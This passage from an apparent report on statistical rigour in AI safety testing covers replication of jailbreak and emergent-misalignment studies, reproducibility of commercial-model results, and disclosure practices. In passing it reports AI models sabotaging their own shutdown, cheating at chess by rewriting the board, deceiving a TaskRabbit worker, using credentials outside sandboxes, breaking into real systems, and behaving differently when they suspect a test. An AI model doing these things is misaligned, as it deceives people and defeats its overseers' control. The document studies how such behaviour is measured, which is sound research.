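The number of attempts is easy to overlook. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack based on fictional scenarios with one that rewrites the request, and changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed which attack ranked higher. Two teams that set up their attempts differently could therefore report different winners without either making a mistake.

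Researchers often can't check whether a model has changed, because companies retire old versions. A second model that hasn't changed can then serve as a control, as ChatGPT-4o did when GPT-5's results reversed over two months.

A repeat test may use both new prompts and a new judge. If the new judge is stricter only on the new prompts, neither change alone explains the difference in results, and changing one thing at a time can miss the cause. The tester should therefore score both the old and new prompts with both judges, which gives four results to compare.

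### What happened when people repeated safety tests

The argument that small safety tests often fail to replicate by chance rests mainly on the arithmetic above, because few failed repeats have been documented. In most of the known cases, the repeat changed how people should interpret the result, and chance wasn't the main reason.

The clearest case of chance is probably the retraining experiment by Latif and colleagues, whose first two tests pointed in opposite directions.

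Scoring explains a better-known failure to replicate. Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that translating harmful requests into a less common language succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. Their paper included the start of one reply, which appeared to give instructions for making a weapon. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues sent the same request to GPT-4 at temperature zero and collected three full replies. All three began much like the published one, but none contained useful information.

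The model complied again, but none of its three replies was useful enough to cause harm. Three replies to one request can't show what the 43% for the whole test should have been. Even for that request, they are compatible with a useful reply up to 63% of the time. The case for a scoring problem is still stronger than the sample suggests, because the new replies resemble the published one, which stopped before the point where its usefulness would have become clear.

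Souly and colleagues also collected much better evidence by having five people rate each of 1,361 replies, from 0 to 1, on how far the model had given in to the harmful request. A method that only checks for refusal phrases scored the replies 0.48 higher on average than people did, while the researchers' own judge scored them only 0.01 higher. They then used their judge to score 37 ways of disguising a request on 313 harmful prompts. Only two averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o, although many papers in this field claim success rates near 100%.

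"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" suggests that the gap is so large because disguises that get past a model's refusals also tend to make its answers worse. The paper tests this by using the same disguises on a model without safety training, which had no refusals to get past, and on harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both cases, the disguises best at preventing refusals tended to produce the poorest answers. A success rate based on refusals will therefore shrink when someone repeats the test and scores usefulness, no matter how many trials either team runs.

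### Two forum findings that held up

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Woodruff and Bostock separately explored whether harmless but odd training data could have the same effect. Bostock's work appeared in a post on the forum LessWrong.

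*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Of the model's coherent replies, 5.88% were misaligned after training on unpopular artistic preferences and 4.52% after training on toilet-themed text. Harmless data can apparently produce some of the effect, so a study of harmful data needs to show a rate clearly above this baseline.

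Distinguishing a 12% failure rate from a 6% baseline takes about 350 independent trials for each model, by the same formula as before. Gupta and colleagues note that many studies of emergent misalignment use only about 50 questions, and sometimes fewer than 10. A few chats would be useless for this comparison, because a model that fails about 6% of the time will usually get through them without a failure.

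Even the baseline misalignment rate depends on the scoring method. Gupta and colleagues scored one set of replies in several ways, changing the judge and whether scores exactly on the cut-off counted, and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. Two teams with identical replies could therefore report rates that differ by a factor of more than three.

Schlatter and colleagues reported that some models sabotaged their own shutdown, even when told to allow it, and interpreted this as self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. More runs of the original test would have measured the rate of sabotage more precisely without helping to choose between these explanations. To choose between them, a tester has to change the instructions and see whether the rate changes.

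### An effect that survived ten new sets of examples

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the repeats into their original experiment. They studied a version of emergent misalignment that needs no training. Gemini 3.1 Pro read eight examples of reckless advice on finance or extreme sports, then answered 64 questions on a wide range of subjects. The examples appeared either as an assistant's answers or as documents to consult.

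Presenting the same advice, word for word, as an assistant's answers raised the share of misaligned replies by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports.

Eight examples could easily have been a lucky choice, so Liu and colleagues drew ten separate sets for each subject. The increase appeared in all ten draws, ranging from 11 to 41 points for finance and from 20 to 44 for sports. If the presentation made no difference, each set would be equally likely to raise or lower the rate, and the chance of all ten pointing the same way would be

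2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 0.002

The direction of the effect is therefore secure, but a single draw would not have given a reliable estimate of its size. A team with one set of finance examples might have published an effect of 11 points or 41. If replies are independent, run-to-run noise alone would typically spread ten such results over no more than about 18 points, so the choice of examples probably accounts for some of the range. Repeating one set ten times would not have shown how results vary with the choice of examples.

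Liu and colleagues then checked several other reasons a repeat might fail. They tried 35 new questions in four text formats, and the increase appeared every time. It was larger than before, at 51 to 68 points, because these questions came from sets meant to bring out bad traits. A second AI judge ranked the two conditions in the same order, as did people who labelled a sample without knowing each reply's condition.

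The result did not hold for every model. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller increase of 10.9 points with the finance examples, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. If another team had repeated the experiment only on GPT-5.5, it would have reported a failed replication, and both teams' results would have been correct. The paper rightly limits its claim to susceptible models.

### Reproducing results from commercial models

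The most systematic reproduction attempt comes from software engineering. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) started with 85 papers from two leading conferences in 2024. Only 18 used OpenAI models and seemed to provide what was needed to rerun the experiments, and only five of those were complete enough to run.

The researchers ran each of the five up to 30 times, or until the cost reached $500. They considered a published number reproducible if it fell within the middle 95% of their own results. None of the five papers was fully reproducible by this standard, two were partly reproducible, and three were not. Some of the results show how different these failures can be:

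| Published result | Original | Middle 95% of repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Successful translations of Python code | 79.9% | 45.6% to 55.3% |
| Successful translations of Go code | 85.5% | 50.1% to 54.5% |
| Precision in finding security flaws | 75.2% | 53.1% to 81.5% |
| Accuracy in finding security flaws | 51.8% | 50.3% to 53.8% |
| Log-reading score on Mac data | 0.881 | 0.896 to 0.902 |

Chance can't explain the translation results, because none of the 15 runs exceeded 56%. A difference in model version may be the reason. The original paper identified the model only as GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to guess which version to use and couldn't test this explanation.

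The precision result counts as reproduced, but this is weak evidence because single runs of that setup ranged from 50% to 82%. The log-reading score counts as a failure, although it was off by less than two points and the newer results were better. Counting successes and failures gives that difference the same weight as the collapse in translation, so the sizes of the differences are more informative.

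When a paper reports many numbers, some will also fail to replicate by chance. The team could check 32 results from the log-reading paper. Seven fell outside the range, but chance alone would explain only one or two.

These papers didn't test safety, so their reproduction rate may not apply to safety research, but the obstacles to reproducing them probably do. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to recover the rest. Eight didn't name the model. Among the 18 more promising papers, ten left out the exact model version in their code, and at least four depended on models that OpenAI had since retired. A safety test with the same gaps can't be repeated, so nobody can find out whether its result was due to chance.

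### When an anecdote is enough

Some influential safety claims began with a single transcript. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the model's developers or users don't want.

Researchers who taught apes sign language relied heavily on impressive anecdotes. A chimpanzee named Washoe, for example, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But nobody had worked out how often apt combinations would appear by chance among all her signs. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. Support for the research collapsed after he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting them.

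Summerfield and colleagues see a similar risk in a famous story about GPT-4. OpenAI's system card, a report published with the model, described GPT-4 trying to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and pretending to be blind so that the worker would agree. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much help the model had.

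Vague words can hide large differences in frequency. One study reported that OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 "often" cheat at chess by hacking the game. Summerfield and colleagues point out that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games and R1 in 8%. The study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, and some of these may have been just bad chess.

They recommend that researchers publish such examples together with how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions. This is good advice and takes little effort, since a tester who has the transcript usually knows how many other transcripts there were.

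Defenders of these demonstrations agree that claims about frequency need counts and controls, but they argue that an anecdote can still prove that something is possible. They are right that one confirmed failure refutes a claim that a model never does something. A single case can also show that a model has an ability. If a model carries out a long and sophisticated deception even once, luck is a poor explanation, although the tester still has to rule out hints from the people running the test.

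Some argue for acting before the evidence is strong, because calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harms were apparent. Gupta and colleagues discuss this argument and accept that early evidence can justify monitoring, incident reports and further testing. They object to describing an uncertain finding as settled, and a company or regulator can act on a finding without doing that.

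The number of attempts can change what an anecdote implies about the failure rate. At 95% confidence, one failure in one attempt implies a failure rate of at least 5%, while one failure in 1,000 attempts implies a rate below 0.5%. The transcript could be identical in both cases, so a reader who sees only the transcript can't tell them apart.

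## What published safety reports disclose, and a worked test plan

Developers rarely publish both the number of failures and the number of attempts. Kaur reviewed nine reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released with their models between 2023 and 2025, and found exact counts of both for only one result. That result is probably the Claude 2 figure of 4 prompts in 328. None of the nine reports showed how closely related the trials were, so readers can't work out the effective sample size. Kaur calls the review preliminary.

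### What a report should include

Kaur proposes a template with 22 items, which a developer would fill in for each model and each category of harm. The most important ones are:

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Unit | Whether one trial is a prompt or a whole attack campaign |
| Counts | Exact numbers of trials and failures, in the same unit |
| Repeats | The number of responses per prompt |
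| Relatedness | The correlation within groups of prompts, and the effective sample size |
| Upper bound | The exact bound, and a second one that allows for related prompts |
| Detectable difference | The smallest difference the test was designed to find, chosen beforehand |
| Sensitivity | How often the method produces failures in a model known to be unsafe, and in an acceptable one |
| Claim | The strongest claim that the design supports |

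The last item would change how developers report clean results. If a model passes all 520 AdvBench prompts, Kaur would let the developer claim only that the rate of harmful outputs is below 1 in 174, which doesn't rule out a harm that occurs once in 10,000 requests. Reporting that the test found no harmful outputs would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean more than the test showed.

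Developers already have the counts that the template asks for and could publish them with no extra work. Kaur argues that they have everything else it asks for too, but this is less true of sensitivity, because Kaur also says that the failure rate for an acceptable model is hard to estimate. A developer who finds the full template too demanding could still fill in the first three rows.

Gautam and colleagues would add the test's configuration. They treat a change to the scenarios, scoring rules, judge, sampling settings or number of reruns as a new test, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. The choice of judge matters a great deal. The smallest judge they tried gave a mild or passing grade to 44% of the cases that their strongest judge considered serious, while two larger ones did so about 10% of the time.

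### Counts in recent disclosures

Most disclosures don't give readers enough information to calculate a rate, but some recent ones include exact counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The exact 95% confidence interval is 10% to 36%, assuming the runs were independent. The rate applies only to that challenge, with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off.

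Large counts can be harder to interpret than small ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude broke into real outside systems during tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, or one in 47,000. Anthropic later found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed, then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Using the wider search, the rate is four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million.

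A model can't break into a real system unless it can reach one, so neither number is a useful failure rate. The first stage of the wider search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. All four incidents happened in tests from one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. The relevant trials are the runs with that kind of access, and there are probably far fewer of them than either total.

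The unit of measurement can also make a failure rate look reassuring. Anthropic reported that some unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". A completion is one reply from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds per task. If a task takes 200 completions and failures are independent, a 0.01% failure rate per completion means about 2% of tasks include a failure.

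According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's broadest behavioural test of that earlier model consisted of 2,300 sessions on about 1,150 scenarios, or about two sessions per scenario. A scenario with no failures in two sessions could still have a failure rate of up to 78%.

Exact counts don't help much if nobody has set a limit. In one biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished the task in time without the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model didn't cross its higher biology threshold, but asks what result would have crossed it. With 16 participants, the 95% interval runs from 54% to 96%, so the exercise couldn't have shown whether the model crossed a limit set anywhere in that range.

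### Separating 3.1%, 3.3% and 39%

AI agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. Anthropic tested several models in sandboxes it had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 used files or login credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

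A small test would probably detect the drop from 39% to about 3%. Seventeen trials per model give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 39% and 3.3%, according to the formula for comparing two failure rates. With Fisher's exact test, 20 trials per model give a 78% chance.

Separating 3.1% from 3.3% is far harder, because the gap is only 0.2 percentage points:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967] / 0.002² ≈ 122,000 trials per model

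The figures probably come from Siren, a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before release. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help the model finish the task. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a news report in Chinese, reports more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 kinds of sandbox, but not the number of runs per scenario.

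Suppose the true failure rates are 3.1% and 3.3%, and each model ran 1,700 scenarios once. The model with the lower rate would have fewer failures in only 61% of such tests, more in 35%, and the same number in 4%. The published order of Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is therefore weak evidence about which is safer.

Checking whether the newer model is much worse is more useful to most people than finding out which of the two is better by a fifth of a percentage point. If the true rates are as reported, about 2,700 trials per model give an 80% chance of showing that Mythos 5.2 is less than one percentage point worse than Opus 5.5.

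The definition of failure makes a much larger difference than 0.2 points, because the same kind of model could accurately be given a failure rate of about 1%, 3% or 25%. Siren separates reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. 杨 reports that Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, and that misaligned use occurred in 0.6% to 1.6%. The 3.1% and 3.3% figures fit the middle category, using what is outside the sandbox.

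The 1,700 scenarios also share 26 sandboxes, with about 65 scenarios in each. Even a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same sandbox would reduce the effective sample size to about 230, and the 95% interval around 3.1% would run from about 1.5% to 6%. This matters if the claim covers weakened sandboxes in general, rather than those 26. The difference from 39% would still be clear.

### What more trials can't fix

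Suppose 2% of requests to a chatbot are in a language that the test leaves out, and the model fails on half of them. The overall failure rate is then at least 1%. A test in English could run for a year without finding any of those failures, and its upper bound on the failure rate would keep falling. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result bounds the failure rate only for the kind of prompts tested, unless something links those prompts to the ones people send.

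Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were about three times as similar in wording to each other as to the real queries, so they don't represent ordinary use, though they weren't meant to. They may still resemble what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

Practical limits can make a test less representative. The 2,100-item set in Kaur's comparison is a reduced version of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. It leaves out items with highly sensitive keywords and keeps only 300 of the rest per category, because commercial services filter such content and limit the number of requests. Running the reduced set more often won't show how a model handles the removed items.

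Models that suspect they are being tested pose a different problem. In a test reported in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the worst case, the model behaves well whenever it has this suspicion, so only the other 4% of trials are informative. A run of 1,000 trials with no failures would then count as only 40, raising the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to 7.2%.

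A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently, so the 96% figure alone doesn't invalidate the results. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a more worrying number from the Mythos 5.2 system card. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states, and an AI judge concluded that awareness of a test had affected a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card contains almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, in either direction.

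A model's awareness that it is being tested could raise the measured failure rate as well as lower it, because a model that believes nothing is real may take risks that it would otherwise avoid. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access.

Testers can measure the effect by writing two versions of each scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. Detecting a difference between failure rates of 3% and 6% takes about 750 trials of each version. But if the model treats both versions as tests, the failure rates will differ little, and testers will need more realistic scenarios rather than more trials.

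### A test from start to verdict

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether it can recommend a chat app to patients with questions about their medicines. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The clinic first writes down the claim it wants to test, which is that the app gives dangerous advice less than 5% of the time when a patient asks one question in a new chat with default settings and memory off. A pharmacist defines "dangerous" in writing, including how to score a reply that gives the right dose but omits a serious warning. The clinic will call the app robust if the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous advice is below 5%, non-robust if the lower bound is above 10%, and undetermined otherwise.

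The clinic draws its prompts at random from 5,000 questions that patients sent to its helpline last year, with personal details removed. This makes the test representative of the helpline and avoids sets of prompts built from the same template. The sample still misses questions that patients would ask a chatbot but not a pharmacist.

The pilot uses 60 of these questions, asked twice each. One question gets dangerous advice both times and another gets it once, for three failures in 120 trials, or 2.5%. The two runs disagree on one question in 60, so the variance within questions is about 0.008, and the variance between questions is about 0.016. Preparing a question costs the clinic about as much as four runs, so the best number of runs per question is

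K = √[(0.008/0.016) × 4] ≈ 1.4

One run per question and two are almost equally good. The clinic chooses one because the exact bounds then apply without correction. Only two questions failed in the pilot, so its variance estimates are very rough, but they give no reason to plan for ten runs per question.

An AI judge also scores the pilot. It catches two of the three failures and wrongly flags 4 of the 117 safe replies. Three failures are too few to measure how often the judge misses one, so the clinic decides to have the pharmacist read every reply in the main test.

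The clinic then puts 30 of the pilot questions to an older model that its pharmacists know is unreliable, and it gives dangerous advice on 12. If the older model had passed them all, a clean result from the app would have been very weak evidence that the app was safe. Gautam and colleagues validated their tool similarly, by comparing models with copies whose refusal behaviour had been removed. With the more reliable judges, a randomly chosen run of the original model had at least an 89% chance of scoring above a run of the copy.

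If the app's true failure rate is 2.5%, as in the pilot, the clinic needs about 400 trials for a good chance of a robust verdict. With 400 trials, the exact bounds allow up to 12 failures for "robust" and require at least 51 for "non-robust". Before starting, the clinic can calculate how often each verdict will occur:

| True failure rate | Robust | Undetermined | Non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | under 1% | 0% |
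| 2.5% | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| 5% | 4% | 96% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| 15% | 0% | 9% | 91% |

The clinic draws 400 new questions and spreads them over ten accounts and ten days, with four questions per account per day. If the company is trying a different version on 10% of accounts, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten accounts has that version. The clinic records the account, date and displayed model name for every chat, and starts again if the company announces an update during the test.

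The plan also fixes the number of trials at exactly 400. Testers may stop at the 13th failure if a robust verdict is the only result they could use, because stopping there can't produce a false robust verdict. They may not add questions after an unwelcome result.

The pharmacist finds 11 dangerous replies, with no more than two on any account or day. The failure rate is 2.75%, the upper bound is 4.5%, and the verdict is "robust". The AI judge flags 18 replies, but only 8 are real failures and the other 10 are false alarms. If the clinic had relied on the judge's count, the verdict would have been "undetermined".

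The published result could read: "In 400 new chats over ten days, the app gave dangerous advice on 11 questions. We drew the questions at random from 5,000 helpline questions and asked each once. The 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous advice is 4.5%, below the 5% limit we had set." The clinic should also publish the scoring rules, the settings and the model name, and save the replies so that others can rescore them.

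The verdict depends heavily on the limit. With 11 failures in 400 trials, the lower bound is 1.5%, so a clinic with a limit of 1% would have called the same app non-robust. At a failure rate of 2.75%, 5,000 questions would produce about 138 dangerous replies. A clinic that finds this number alarming has set its limit too high, and it is better to notice that before the test.

With 15 failures, the upper bound would have been 5.7% and the verdict would have been undetermined. The clinic could publish that result or plan a larger test with fresh questions.

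### The case for testing less

Four hundred chats take more than 13 hours at two minutes each, and the pharmacist then has to read the replies. Each run of a long agent task takes much more time and computing. Gautam and colleagues validated their tool on a single set of eight scenarios, because measuring the differences between sets would have exceeded their computing budget.

Rate limits can rule out some tests. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 prompts per three hours in chat apps. At that rate, the 122,000 trials needed to distinguish 3.1% from 3.3% would take more than three months per model, and the company might well have replaced both models by then.

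Fast disclosure is also valuable. Anthropic says it used an automated search for its first set of incidents partly to disclose them sooner. The search missed the transcripts with the fourth incident, which a slower search might have found, but the public learned about the first three on July 30 instead of in September.

The strongest argument for smaller tests is that testers could put the same effort into finding new kinds of failure. A skilled tester who spends a day trying unusual situations may find a failure that no number of runs on the old prompts would reveal. This is a good reason not to run 122,000 trials to rank two similar models, but it doesn't justify calling a model robust after ten trials. A tester who prefers to explore can report the failures found without claiming that the model is robust.

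### What twenty chats can show

A tester with time for only 20 chats can still make some firm claims. The table assumes 20 different prompts, drawn at random from one kind of request, with each bound at 95% confidence:

| Confirmed failures in 20 chats | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | The failure rate is below 14% |
| 1 | The app can fail on such requests, at a rate below 22% |
| 5 | The failure rate is above 10% |
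| 8 | The failure rate is above 20% |

If the tester sends one prompt 20 times instead, the same bounds apply only to that prompt. In either case, the tester needs to report all 20 chats, including the uneventful ones.

Twenty chats can't support a claim that an app's failure rate is below 5% or 1%, even if all of them are clean. Twenty chats per app are enough to compare two apps if the gap is large. If one app fails in none of its 20 chats and the other fails in five, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. If the second app fails in only four, the p-value is 0.11, and the tester can't say which app is safer.
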